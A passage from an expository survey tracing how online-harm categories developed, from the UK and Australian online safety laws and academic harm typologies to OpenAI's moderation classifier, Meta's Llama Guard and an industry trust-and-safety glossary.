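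By the time ministers introduced a bill in March 2022, the duty had become narrower than many of its critics assumed. Ministers would list the kinds of content they considered harmful to adults. The largest services would have to assess the risk from each kind and state in their terms of service how they would treat it, but they could lawfully leave it up. Supporters saw this as a transparency rule that would expose companies that promised to act on racist abuse or suicide promotion and then did nothing.

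Opponents argued that a company facing fines of up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue would delete whatever looked doubtful, and would be under pressure to delete any speech that a minister had officially named as harmful. In 2021, a House of Lords committee had already proposed that Parliament instead criminalise content harmful enough to justify it and leave the rest alone. Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate for the Conservative leadership, said the state should not be legislating for hurt feelings. The supporters were right about what the bill required, but the opponents were predicting how companies would react to it, and that prediction was never tested because the duty never took effect.

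On 28 November 2022 the government dropped the duties covering material that is legal but harmful to adults. Instead, the largest services would have to enforce their own terms consistently and give adults tools to filter out some lawful material, such as posts that promote suicide or eating disorders. The duties to protect children stayed. Samaritans, the suicide-prevention charity, objected that more user control was no substitute for holding sites to account. Ministers also promised a new offence of encouraging self-harm, much as the Lords committee had recommended, which would give a clearer definition to one of the harms the White Paper had listed as less clearly defined. The filters and the offence both became part of the Online Safety Act 2023.

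The phrase "legal but harmful" stayed in use after the duty was dropped. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) uses it as one of five labels for posts about suicide, along with "potentially harmful" for posts that might trigger some people and leave others unaffected. The second label describes the difficulty the British bill ran into. Whether such a post does harm depends on who reads it, and moderators and ministers usually don't know that.

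### Australia's complaints and classes

Australia took a different route with its Online Safety Act 2021, in force since January 2022. Most of the Act's schemes start with a complaint to a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, who can order a service to remove material, usually within 24 hours. Each scheme has its own threshold:

- For the cyberbullying of a child, the material must target a particular Australian child and be seriously threatening, intimidating, harassing or humiliating.
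- For the abuse of an adult, the bar is higher. An ordinary reasonable person would have to conclude that somebody probably intended serious harm to a particular Australian adult, and would also have to regard the material as menacing, harassing or offensive.
- For image-based abuse, which means sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without consent, the absence of consent is enough, and the complainant need not prove harm.
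- For illegal and restricted content, the Act borrows the national classification system for films, publications and games. Class 1 is material that classifiers would refuse to rate at all, such as child sexual abuse material or the promotion of terrorism. Class 2 is material they would restrict to adults, such as pornography.

This arrangement largely avoids the British dispute. The Commissioner decides only whether one message to one person meets a test, not whether trolling in general is a harm, and class 2 restricts access to lawful adult material. The drawback is that some harms have no complainant. A post that vilifies a whole ethnic group targets no particular adult, and neither does a false rumour that keeps voters at home, though Britain's table did list disinformation.

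### Two typologies from researchers

Researchers wanted definitions that moderators and software could apply to a single post. Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, started from the public rules of Discord, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They added a UN human rights treaty, proposals from civil society and advice from health organisations, then looked for what these had in common. All three worked at Sentropy Technologies, a moderation company. They arrived at 13 types in four groups:

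- **Hate and harassment:** doxing (publishing someone's private details), identity attack, identity misrepresentation, insult, sexual aggression and threat of violence.
- **Self-inflicted harm:** eating disorder promotion and self-harm.
- **Ideological harm:** misinformation, and a joint type for extremism, terrorism and organised crime.
- **Exploitation:** adult sexual services, child sexual abuse material and scams.

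The definitions matter more than the headings. Banko and her colleagues avoided words such as "hateful" and "toxic", which annotators interpret in different ways, and for most types they listed what does not count. Identity attacks, for instance, include attacks on Muslims but not attacks on Islam. They also put content that calls for different responses into separate types. Child sexual abuse material is separate from insults that use sexual words, for example, because companies in most countries have to report the abuse material to the police, while the insults rarely have legal consequences.

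The types can overlap. "Time to shoot up this school" is a threat of violence, and a threat to shoot someone that uses a racial slur for them is also an identity attack. Later researchers have limited such overlaps. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), annotators gave each harmful video a main category and at most one other, and had to record low confidence whenever they hesitated.

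Banko and colleagues did not always follow their own principles. Their type for child sexual abuse material includes grooming, sexual remarks to a child, and showing a child adult pornography. None of these is "material" in the sense that hotlines had spent years establishing, and hash matching cannot detect them. Their placement of misinformation under ideological harm is also debatable, since a fake cancer cure need not involve an ideology. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024), which draws on several earlier schemes, notes that placement when it discusses information harms. The 2020 paper does not test the typology, though Banko and colleagues said they would later report whether their definitions improved datasets and models.

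*SoK* (Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, 2021) classifies attacks by how they work instead of by what a post contains. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security.) The team, from Google and several universities, covered only hate and harassment, and reviewed more than 150 research papers and news stories. Three of the researchers developed seven criteria for telling attacks apart. The first two are whether the attacker wants the target to see the attack and whether the attacker wants others to see it. The third is whether the attack needs text, images or other media. The other four are whether it requires deceiving an audience, deceiving an authority, amplification, or privileged access to information, an account or a device. The paper groups attacks that meet similar criteria into seven classes.

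| Class | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Needs only text, images or other media | Bullying, threats |
| Content leakage | Exposes private information to an audience | Doxing, sharing intimate images |
| Overloading | Needs amplification | A crowd voting down someone's videos |
| False reporting | Deceives an authority | Sending armed police to someone's home with a false emergency call |
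| Impersonation | Deceives an audience | A fake profile in the target's name |
| Surveillance | Needs privileged access and can stay hidden | A husband secretly monitoring his wife's phone |
| Lockout and control | Uses privileged access to take control away | Changing the password to the target's account |

Thomas and his colleagues noted what an attacker probably wants, such as silencing someone or ruining a reputation, but they chose not to sort attacks by harm, because an engineer can't tell from the harm what to build. Their scheme shows where content moderation can't help. A filter for abusive language could catch much of the first class, but there is no text for it to check when a husband is monitoring his wife's phone. Banko and colleagues also mention false emergency calls, but only as a possible result of doxing, and their typology has no category for covert surveillance.

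The drawback is a narrow scope. Thomas and colleagues left out violent extremism and misinformation because people who spread propaganda want to reach as many others as possible, whereas harassers pick a target. They admit that the two can overlap. "Pizzagate" began as a conspiracy theory about a Washington restaurant and ended with harassment of its staff and an armed man inside the restaurant.

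The team also surveyed 50,000 people in 22 countries over three years. About 48% reported some form of hate or harassment, including 7% who reported stalking, 6% who said someone they knew had taken over their account, and 5% who reported sustained bullying. The odds of experiencing abuse rose 1.3-fold over the period, and people aged 18 to 24 and LGBTQ+ people faced higher risks. Because the figures are self-reported, they include abuse that no moderator saw, but they also depend on what each participant counted as abuse.

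### Whether people apply the same labels

Researchers usually measure how consistently annotators label the same posts with a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.80 and considered 0.667 the lowest defensible figure. Banko and colleagues collected results from earlier work on abusive language, and most were far below that. When Ross and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge tweets for hate speech, alpha reached 0.3 at best, even among those who had read Twitter's definition. A widely used set of Wikipedia comments with "toxicity" labels scored 0.45, although ten people had judged each comment. In another dataset, most annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all of them agreed on that label for only 1.3%.

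Waseem and Hovy (2016) reported much higher agreement, 0.84, after replacing a general definition with eleven specific tests, such as whether a tweet contains a racist or sexist slur. They used a different coefficient, Cohen's kappa, on different tweets, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is large, and it supports Banko's preference for criteria over adjectives. The drawback is that the tests reflect their writers' view of what hate speech is, and a team with a different view will write different tests.

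In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared how different teams had labelled six public English datasets, using terms such as "hate speech", "toxic", "offensive", "aggression" and "sexism". They read the definitions and mapped the labels onto a common set, for example by treating "sexism" in one dataset and "misogyny" in another as the same category. Then they converted every message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its words, and averaged the vectors in each category. If two teams had used a label in the same way, their averages should be close together. Finally, they ran the datasets through Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, and found that its performance varied with the dataset and the category.

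Fortuna and colleagues concluded that researchers use many different definitions for equivalent concepts, which makes most of the datasets incompatible. One team treated "hate speech" and "offensive" as mutually exclusive labels for a tweet, while the Wikipedia team allowed a comment to carry several labels. "Aggression" in one dataset means any aggressive message, but in another it applies only within hate speech against women or immigrants. The Wikipedia data was also internally inconsistent. Insults were supposed to be a subtype of toxic comments, yet Fortuna and colleagues found 301 comments marked as insults but not as toxic. Another 317 marked obscene and 22 marked as threats also lacked the toxic label.

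A classifier learns these habits from its training data. If a company trains one model on "toxic" comments and another on "offensive" tweets, a difference between their results may reflect the annotators' instructions rather than users' behaviour. Kurt Thomas, who led the Google study, warned in a talk about it that because people interpret hate differently, such classifiers protect some users less, especially those most at risk.

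Academic definitions of the same behaviour are also inconsistent. Knittel and Menking's *Bridging Theory & Practice* (2024) reviewed 75 works on harassment and cyberbullying and found that they had no consistent definition of either term and used the two interchangeably. None of the studies used posts that platforms had removed. Researchers have therefore built their categories largely from what moderators left online, so the categories probably under-represent the worst material. Hosseini Moghaddam (2025) has since proposed another taxonomy of abusive language, intended to create a shared understanding.

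### Whether people agree on how bad it is

Moderators cannot review everything at once, so they need to rank harms as well as name them. Other professions rank cases by different criteria. A criminal court considers how much harm someone did and whether they meant it, a police dispatcher asks who is in danger right now, and a psychiatrist looks at how long symptoms have lasted. The dispatcher would put a threat to attack a school this afternoon first, while the psychiatrist might worry more about months of daily insults.

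These comparisons come from *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 52 people over ten months. Forty were experts, mostly moderation and policy staff at two companies, and twelve were ordinary users. Each participant sorted 20 cards, with labels such as "hate speech" or "animal abuse", from most to least severe and explained their choices aloud. The cards gave only written examples because showing real material would have been traumatic and in some cases illegal.

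The researchers were interested in the reasons more than in the ranking. They identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial), which often occur together. Sextortion can cause all four. They also identified eight dimensions that make a harm seem better or worse:

- whose perspective one takes: the person responsible, a viewer or the target
- whether the person responsible seems to have meant it
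- whether the person harmed had a choice
- the judge's own experience of similar harm
- how many people it affects
- how urgent it is
- how vulnerable the target is
- whether it happens in public or in private

Participants mostly agreed on which end of each dimension was worse. They thought harm to a child was worse than the same harm to an adult, for example. They split on the last dimension, with some considering public abuse worse and others private abuse. They also disagreed about how much a dimension should count. One participant was lenient about parents who post bath-time pictures of their children because the parents mean no harm. Another thought the parents' intentions were irrelevant because a stranger with other intentions may find the picture. Participants disagreed more sharply about choice. A few played down the sharing of intimate images without consent because the victim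 had taken or sent the pictures, but most rejected that view. Including "agency" in a severity scale could therefore introduce victim-blaming.

That study examined reasoning in a small group, in English, and all the ordinary users lived in North America. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about the severity of 66 types of harm taken from platform rules. Each participant judged a random 33. For each type, participants imagined seeing an example on Facebook, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. They then named the fine they would impose on the person who posted it and the sum Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. They could enter any amount,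 including zero.

The team capped extreme answers, rescaled everyone's figures to the same range, and averaged the two sums into a severity score. Each country's scores, ranked from least to most severe, fitted an exponential curve, severity = A·e^(kx), where x is the rank and k is the growth rate. The growth rate ranged from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam. In the United States, child exploitation imagery scored almost 15 times as high as clickbait, the mildest item, but only 1.9 times as high on an ordinary five-point scale of how upsetting the content was.

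There is convincing evidence that people see a far wider range of severity than a five-point scale can record, but the exact numbers are less reliable. Scores sorted from lowest to highest are bound to rise, so a good fit does not show that an exponential is the right shape. The American curve also predicts a ratio of about 7 between the highest and lowest scores, not 15. The rescaling subtracted each person's lowest figure from all their others, which inflates the ratios. The results therefore don't justify telling a moderation team that one case of child exploitation "equals" fifteen pieces of clickbait.

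The countries agreed about the top and bottom of the ranking but not the middle. Clickbait came last or second to last in every country, and harm to vulnerable groups generally ranked near the top. For 18 of the 66 types, however, at least two countries' ranks were 33 or more places apart. Ranks for marijuana sales varied most overall, but the widest gaps between two countries, 45 places, were for pictures of self-injury and for the sexualisation of minors. The gap on sexualisation suggests that the broad international agreement on child abuse material weakens when a picture is suggestive but does not show abuse.

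Jiang and colleagues grouped the countries into five clusters (Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, Vietnam with Indonesia, and Egypt and Turkey each alone) and suggested that platforms might moderate by group. The clusters are loose, since the Philippines and the United States are in different ones but their rankings correlate at 0.84, more closely than those of Vietnam and Indonesia. The study also had only about 200 participants per country, and each harm received roughly 100 ratings in each country, so a company should hesitate to build regional rules on these clusters.

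The team warned against turning public opinion directly into policy, since users may not know what effects a harm has. American participants, for instance, ranked pictures of eating disorders low. Facebook funded the study, and Jiang had joined the company by the time it was published, but the results reflect poorly on a company that applies one set of rules worldwide.

This implies that companies and regulators working on a global list can share descriptions of harms more easily than a ranking of them. The descriptions also need care because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the 66 types came from platforms based mostly in the United States, and participants elsewhere were judging translations. The survey could not include a harm for which those platforms had no word.

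*AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that a scale should record only the order of harms, because annotators may readily agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing by how much. That is sensible for harms that differ so much in severity, but people in the eight-country survey disagreed about the order as well. *BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation tool for language models, avoids comparing topics by giving each of its 11 topics its own four levels of severity. For invasion of privacy, discussing the subject is level 1 and giving instructions that someone could act on is level 4. Operators in different countries can then use the same labels but block different levels. For drugs, one might block level 2 and above, and another only level 4.

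### Institutions and collective harms

Nearly all of these lists describe something that one user does to another. In *Co-creating a Transdisciplinary Map of Technology-mediated Harms, Risks and Vulnerabilities*, Domínguez Hernández, Ramokapane and colleagues (2023) criticised this focus. They quoted a definition from the debate on the British bill, under which online harms are user-generated content or behaviour that is illegal or could cause significant physical or psychological harm to a person. They argued that this definition treats users as the problem and gives too little weight to institutions and to collective harms such as damage to democracy. It leaves out a company that designs a feed to keep teenagers scrolling until two in the morning, and a public body whose software wrongly refuses people benefits, because neither harm comes from what users post.

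The criticism applies more to the bill than to the White Paper, which included threats to "our way of life" and discussed "designed addiction", with the endless scroll as an example. But the White Paper's table of harms covered addictive design only as "excessive screen time", which describes what children do, so a regulator working from the table would have had no category for the feed itself.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues spent 18 months building an interactive map of online harms for their British research centre, which had more than 100 experts from many disciplines. They found that computer scientists tend to classify harms in order to detect them, while social scientists classify them in order to define them or inform the law. The team gave up on a fixed taxonomy and kept the map open to revision, so that people could use and debate it together without first agreeing on terms.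 This suits a research centre, but moderators need categories they can apply immediately, and regulators need settled ones before they can fine a company.

By 2023, some schemes counted sources of harm other than users. Livingstone and Stoilova's "contract" column of 2021 covers what businesses and public bodies do to children. Taxonomies of algorithmic harm count a biased or faulty system itself as a source. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 goes furthest in law by obliging the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks their own design creates, including risks to elections and public debate. A recommendation algorithm can therefore count as a source of risk under the Act even if every post it promotes is lawful.

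## Language models bring moderation categories into AI safety, 2021 to 2023

Language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word, pushed AI developers into writing content policies, which had mostly been a job for social media companies. A forum publishes what its users write and can suspend the account of someone who insults others, but a company that runs a chatbot has to answer for what its own product writes and has no account to suspend when the product insults a customer.

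OpenAI began using moderation categories before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, because other companies were already building products on its models. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explained in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that a developer may want assurance that its models will not produce content its policies forbid, while its customers want control over sensitive uses, such as education, and over risks to their brands. Chatbots then made the models available to the general public. By 2023, Meta was advising companies that used its Llama 2 model to check all user inputs and model responses, as Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) noted in *Llama Guard*.

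The developers' early lists had little in common. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue of 26 taxonomies, includes eight topics from an OpenAI project, one of which is romantic and family relationships. It also includes 20 tags, from "animal abuse" to "other", that Anthropic applied to its testers' attacks on its own models. Meta checked the safety of Llama 2 in three categories: crime, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law.

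### Harms without an offender

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, lists 21 risks in six areas, each with its own mechanism. It labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated". The researchers collected the risks from work on AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender, linguistics, and technology in society, as well as from civil society and press reports, and added others from their own experience.

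| Area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model faithfully reproduces unjust or toxic patterns in its training text | It defines a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous information | It leaks somebody's personal data |
| Misinformation | The model rates false statements as probable | It gives bad medical advice |
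| Malicious uses | A person deliberately uses the model to cause harm | A fraudster writes personalised scams |
| Human-computer interaction | The system talks with people directly | A user trusts it too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environment | Some groups get the benefits and others bear the costs | Writers and artists lose income |

A moderator would recognise toxic language and most of the malicious uses. Much of the rest involves no offender, and a typical platform has no rule that would forbid that definition of a family. Weidinger and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harm caused by discrimination. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, for example by recommending fewer women to recruiters. Representational harm occurs when it stereotypes, misrepresents or demeans a group, whether or not anyone loses a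 job. In one study they cited, the language model GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases.

A moderator could delete a sentence that calls Muslims terrorists, but some stereotypes appear only across many texts. If a model writes a thousand fantasy stories and every villain is a man, no single story is objectionable. Weidinger and colleagues called this "distributional" stereotyping, and a filter that reads one text at a time cannot detect it.

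Sorting by mechanism helps a developer decide where to intervene. If a model leaks private data because the data was in its training text, the developer can remove the data from that text. But identical sentences can fall into different areas. A false polling date is misinformation if the model made a mistake and malicious use if someone asked for it, and a moderator who finds it on a social network usually can't tell which.

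The list also left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, such as superintelligence, and referred readers to the literature on existential risk. It therefore did more to connect moderation with responsible AI than with the part of AI safety concerned with losing control of a system. It still became a common starting point. The MIT AI Risk Repository adopted a 2022 version as its initial framework, partly because this and related papers were among the most cited it had found (*The AI risk repository*, 2024).

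Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, looked beyond language models and used a more systematic method. They searched a computing database for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", followed up citations, and added reports from organisations outside universities. After exclusions they had 172 sources. Two researchers recorded how each source defined harm and created a new code whenever they met a new type. The team then merged codes such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and usually kept the most common term in each cluster. It arrived at five types:

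- Representational harms, as when a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms, as when advertisers use race to decide who sees housing offers.
- Quality-of-service harms, as when speech recognition gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
- Interpersonal harms, as when a man uses an app to interfere with his former partner's car.
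- Societal harms, such as misinformation, damage to democracy and pollution.

Quality of service was the biggest departure from moderation lists, because when software misses a speaker's words, nobody has said or done anything offensive to that speaker. One of Shelby's 20 sub-types, "technology-facilitated violence", covers harassment, stalking, doxing and the sharing of intimate images, which Thomas and colleagues had divided among several classes of attack.

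Shelby and colleagues reported that researchers agreed most about harms such as representational and allocative harms. However, they had searched for both terms because these were already popular in machine learning, so their method partly produced the agreement. They also acknowledged that their mostly academic, English-language sources favour Western views. Their best idea for a shared vocabulary was to arrange terms by level of detail. Someone writing general guidance can refer to representational harm, while an engineer building a test can specify that the system must not erase a particular group.

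### OpenAI's moderation categories

OpenAI needed moderation categories that software could apply to millions of texts. Markov and colleagues chose five categories, divided three of them by severity, and specified what content was acceptable.

| Category | Undesired | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | S3: involves minors. S2: depicts acts that could be illegal in real life. S1: other erotic content | S0: medical or educational content |
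| Hateful | H2: threatens or calls for violence. H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0: neutral mention of a group, or a quotation for the purpose of comment |
| Violence | V2: extremely graphic. V1: threatens or supports violence | V0: neutral depiction in context |
| Self-harm | Describes self-harm graphically or supports it | No separate sub-category |
| Harassment | Could torment somebody in real life or make harassment more likely | No separate sub-category |

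Any large social network would have had similar categories. The sub-categories let a customer treat a call to kill all members of a group differently from a claim that they are dishonest, and they reduced disagreement between annotators. The classifier gave eight scores, one for each of the five categories and one for each of the sub-categories S3, H2 and V2.

Outside annotators labelled texts, OpenAI's auditors checked some of the labels, and the two groups met regularly to discuss borderline cases and disagreements. After each meeting, OpenAI tightened the definitions in the labelling instructions and added examples.

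Checking random texts was nearly useless because almost 97% of them were safe, so an annotator could have agreed with the auditor that often by marking everything safe. OpenAI instead audited ten texts per category that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier scored as probably undesired. It also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. It flagged texts where a model's prediction differed from the label, and auditors checked a sample of them. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, annotators relabeled the whole flagged set.

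Harmful texts were also hard to find. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine which texts people label next. Some texts were selected at random, some because they scored high, and some because the classifier's predictions for them were the least certain. About 40% of the texts selected this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. OpenAI also used GPT-3 to write some of the initial training texts for self-harm, because public examples were scarce.

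One early version of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either social groups or objects such as a black blanket, to teach the classifier that neither the adjective nor the group alone makes a text hateful. Some bias remained, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

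The most useful result for a shared typology came when Markov and colleagues tested classifiers on OpenAI's own traffic. They used a score that approaches 1 when a classifier finds nearly all the undesired texts and raises few false alarms. A classifier trained on some 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 for hate and 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the scores to 0.551 and 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from the traffic raised them to 0.843 and 0.621. The self-harm figures partly reflect a shortage of public data. But public hate speech datasets were plentiful, so the gap in the hate scores suggests that tweets and web comments were poor training data for classifying prompts, which were usually much longer and often contained worked examples.

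OpenAI then compared its classifier with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity tool. OpenAI's classifier did better on OpenAI's public test set, scoring 0.797 for hate against Perspective's 0.691, while Perspective did better on four of the five labels in Jigsaw's own data. Markov and colleagues had expected each tool to do better on data labeled with its own taxonomy. To compare the two, they had to treat Jigsaw's "toxic" as "harassment", and they found no equivalent in Perspective for self-harm. They also acknowledged that their data was largely American and that only about 5% of the training texts were not in English.

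### Llama Guard puts the categories in the prompt

OpenAI's classifier could apply only the categories it was trained on. In December 2023 Inan and colleagues at Meta released Llama Guard, a small language model that takes the categories as input each time it is used. The six categories they used were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

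Llama Guard's prompt contains each category with a description of what is and isn't allowed, the conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the chatbot's. If the model classifies a message as unsafe, it also names the category violated. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer counts as criminal planning.

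For training data, Meta took opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, and had its own models write both cooperative answers and refusals. Meta's testers labelled the prompt and the answer separately in 13,997 pairs. They marked 678 more answers than prompts as unsafe, so at least 678 safe prompts received unsafe answers, which a filter that checked only prompts would have missed.

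To train the model to follow the categories written in its prompt, the team sometimes deleted the violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe". A customer could therefore change the policy by editing the prompt, and later classifiers extended this approach to any written policy.

Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts, against 0.764 for OpenAI's tool, which again shows the advantage of being tested on the taxonomy a tool was built for. The comparison on OpenAI's dataset is more informative. Llama Guard scored 0.847 there with only OpenAI's categories in the prompt and 0.872 with a few examples for each category, against 0.856 for OpenAI's tool. Some of the scores for single categories are based on very little data. Meta had only 89 self-harm prompts and kept about a quarter of its data for testing, which leaves roughly 22 self-harm prompts in the test set.

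Inan and colleagues also wrote that harms in human-written content are "typically limited to hate speech". That may describe the public datasets they cited, but moderators also dealt with scams and child abuse material. The remark is a small example of how AI developers could borrow moderation's categories and still underestimate the range of harms that moderators handled.

### Posts, requests and answers

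Other people have usually seen a post by the time a moderator reviews it. A request to a chatbot is normally private, and only one person may read the answer. Moderation rules protect a post's audience and the people it targets, so a developer who applies them to a private conversation first has to work out whom they would protect.

The content differs too. OpenAI's 2022 categories mostly describe offensive, threatening or explicit text. A polite, accurate guide to making an illegal drug is none of these. When Inan and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool on Meta's prompts, it scored 0.666 for violence and hate, but 0.085 for controlled substances and 0.035 for guns and illegal weapons. OpenAI's list had no category for either of the last two subjects, so those scores are little evidence about the quality of its engineering.

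A chatbot's instructions may also have no victim when it gives them. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) points out that some risks become harms only under certain conditions. An explanation of how to shoplift, for example, hurts nobody until someone uses it to steal, and the person who asked may be a novelist or a shop's security guard. The developer therefore has only a hazard to assess when the chatbot answers.

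A moderation category suited to posts can work badly for chatbots, as OpenAI's 2022 self-harm category shows. Suppose a teenager describes in graphic detail how she hurt herself last night. On a forum, hiding her post may protect other vulnerable people. If she types the same words to a chatbot, there are no other readers to protect, and a developer that automatically blocks flagged requests cuts her off when she may need help. The category also groups her with people who encourage others to hurt themselves.

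By the end of 2023 OpenAI had added separate labels for self-harm "intent" and "instructions", so a developer could direct the teenager to support and still block a request for methods. Meta's Llama Guard also had rules for the chatbot's reply. If someone expresses an intention to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources is classed as unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive. That rule is defensible for a chatbot, but applying it to a forum would remove kind comments from friends.

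These filters included few of the harms that Weidinger and Shelby had added. Neither OpenAI's five categories nor Meta's six covered unfair allocation or poor service for some groups, and Llama Guard had no category for the "unqualified advice" that Meta had checked for in Llama 2. This is partly because a classifier can label an insult from a single message, but would have to examine many decisions about many people to detect that a system recommends fewer women for jobs.

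### The same developers' later tools

In 2026 OpenAI still offers a moderation model from September 2024. It builds on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories. Eleven were in use by the end of 2023. The other two are "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts, and "illicit/violent". The classifier scores 0.832 for harassment, up from 0.619 in 2022, but its score for hate is almost unchanged, at 0.790 compared with 0.797. OpenAI cites the same public dataset for both sets of results, though it may have relabelled the texts since.

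According to OpenAI's current guide, developers can request separate scores for a user's message and the model's answer, but both use the same 13 categories. OpenAI warns that a refusal can be flagged because it discusses harmful content, and advises developers not to treat scores as automatic decisions to block. It also tells them never to submit known child sexual abuse material. Approved organisations can check images with a separate classifier, so the material's legal status still determines which tool a developer may use.

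Meta soon dropped its six categories. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) describes Llama Guard 2 as using 11 categories from a taxonomy by Vidgen and colleagues, which was a forerunner of the AILuminate benchmark. The study also tested Llama Guard 2 on social media posts and found that only five of the 11 categories corresponded well to the study's own.

Newer lists mix the two fields' concerns more openly. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of tools that supervise language models, tests requests and answers separately but applies the same 11 categories to both. Hate speech, self-harm and sexual content appear beside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three of the categories come from the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The evaluation omits the fourth risk, loss of control, as not applicable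 to testing this kind of tool.

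## An industry glossary and the World Economic Forum's typology, from 2023

Moderators had yet to agree on their own terms when AI developers were borrowing their categories for filters. Two groups tried to settle the terms in the summer of 2023. In July the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), the industry body that David Sullivan heads, published a glossary recording what company staff already mean by the terms they use at work. In August the World Economic Forum published a typology that sorts online harms into six groups, which it proposed as shared categories for governments, companies and charities.

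### Recording how moderators talk

DTSP's members suggested a glossary soon after the partnership's launch in February 2021, and work began in earnest early the next year. Badiei and colleagues, who describe how they made it, wanted a reference that new employees could consult on the job. They also hoped it would help companies agree on baseline meanings and help regulators and scholars understand what trust and safety work involves. They argued that glossaries can build trust during heated disputes, citing the joint glossary of nuclear terms compiled by the five official nuclear powers. Their evidence for this is thin, because the source they cite is a statement by the five governments themselves.

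The Trust & Safety Professional Association and some moderation vendors already had glossaries, and a coalition at the UN's Internet Governance Forum had presented a detailed glossary of platform law in 2021. Badiei and colleagues admired the coalition's work but thought it too long to use easily or update regularly. It also had no entry for "trust and safety".

Alex Feerst, a trust and safety practitioner with training in law and English literature, edited the glossary. The team interviewed industry leaders, asked DTSP's partner companies to review the definitions, previewed a version at TrustCon in 2022 and then invited public comments. The definitions were meant for busy beginners, but they kept growing as the drafters added examples, product-specific exceptions and points of national law. After the consultation, the drafters cut each definition to one or two sentences and moved the rest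 into a "commentary" below it.

Badiei and colleagues found that the shorter definitions attracted more agreement, unsurprisingly, since the disputed cases had moved to the commentary. The team also removed "data protection" and "denial of service" (an attack that floods a site with traffic) because privacy and security professionals already had glossaries that covered such terms.

Recording how people use a term has a drawback, as DTSP's definition of "abuse" shows. *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025), an ISO/IEC international standard that DTSP drafted, defines abuse as using a service in a way that violates the provider's own rules, generally because this raises the risk of harm or undermines the service. By that definition, a classmate's cruel "nice sweater" comment is not abuse if no rule forbids it, but it could become abuse if the company changed its rules. Moderators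 probably use the word this way, but a researcher who used this definition to compare abuse on two services would partly be comparing their rules.

### Objections to the draft glossary

Several people complained that the draft was too American. Australia's eSafety Commissioner pointed to its definition of defamation and its references to a section of US copyright law. Badiei and colleagues were not surprised, since nearly everyone who worked on the glossary lived in the United States or worked for a company based there. They removed national references from the definitions and broadened the entry on defamation. They also conceded that starting in English could reinforce its privileged position in moderation, where staff and software do worse in other languages.

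DTSP kept some references to US copyright law in the commentary because a takedown request under that law can remove a file worldwide. Copyright also raised a dispute over whether to give legal or working definitions. Legally, copyright is a set of rights that differs from country to country, but moderators know it as the reason they receive takedown notices, often in huge numbers. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, objected that the draft definition seemed to put rights holders' interests above the public's. DTSP adopted many of the clinic's changes and noted the influence of US law in the commentary, but still described how moderators use the term. It stated at the start of the glossary that the definitions are not legal ones.

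The Argentine research centre CELE, which studies freedom of expression, told DTSP that trust and safety looked less like a discipline than "a way of grouping certain practices within private corporations". CELE warned that calling it a discipline might suggest a consensus about the field's concerns and problems that may not exist. Badiei and colleagues replied that the field's academic status was outside the glossary's scope, but accepted that many of its terms lacked broad consensus, especially worldwide.

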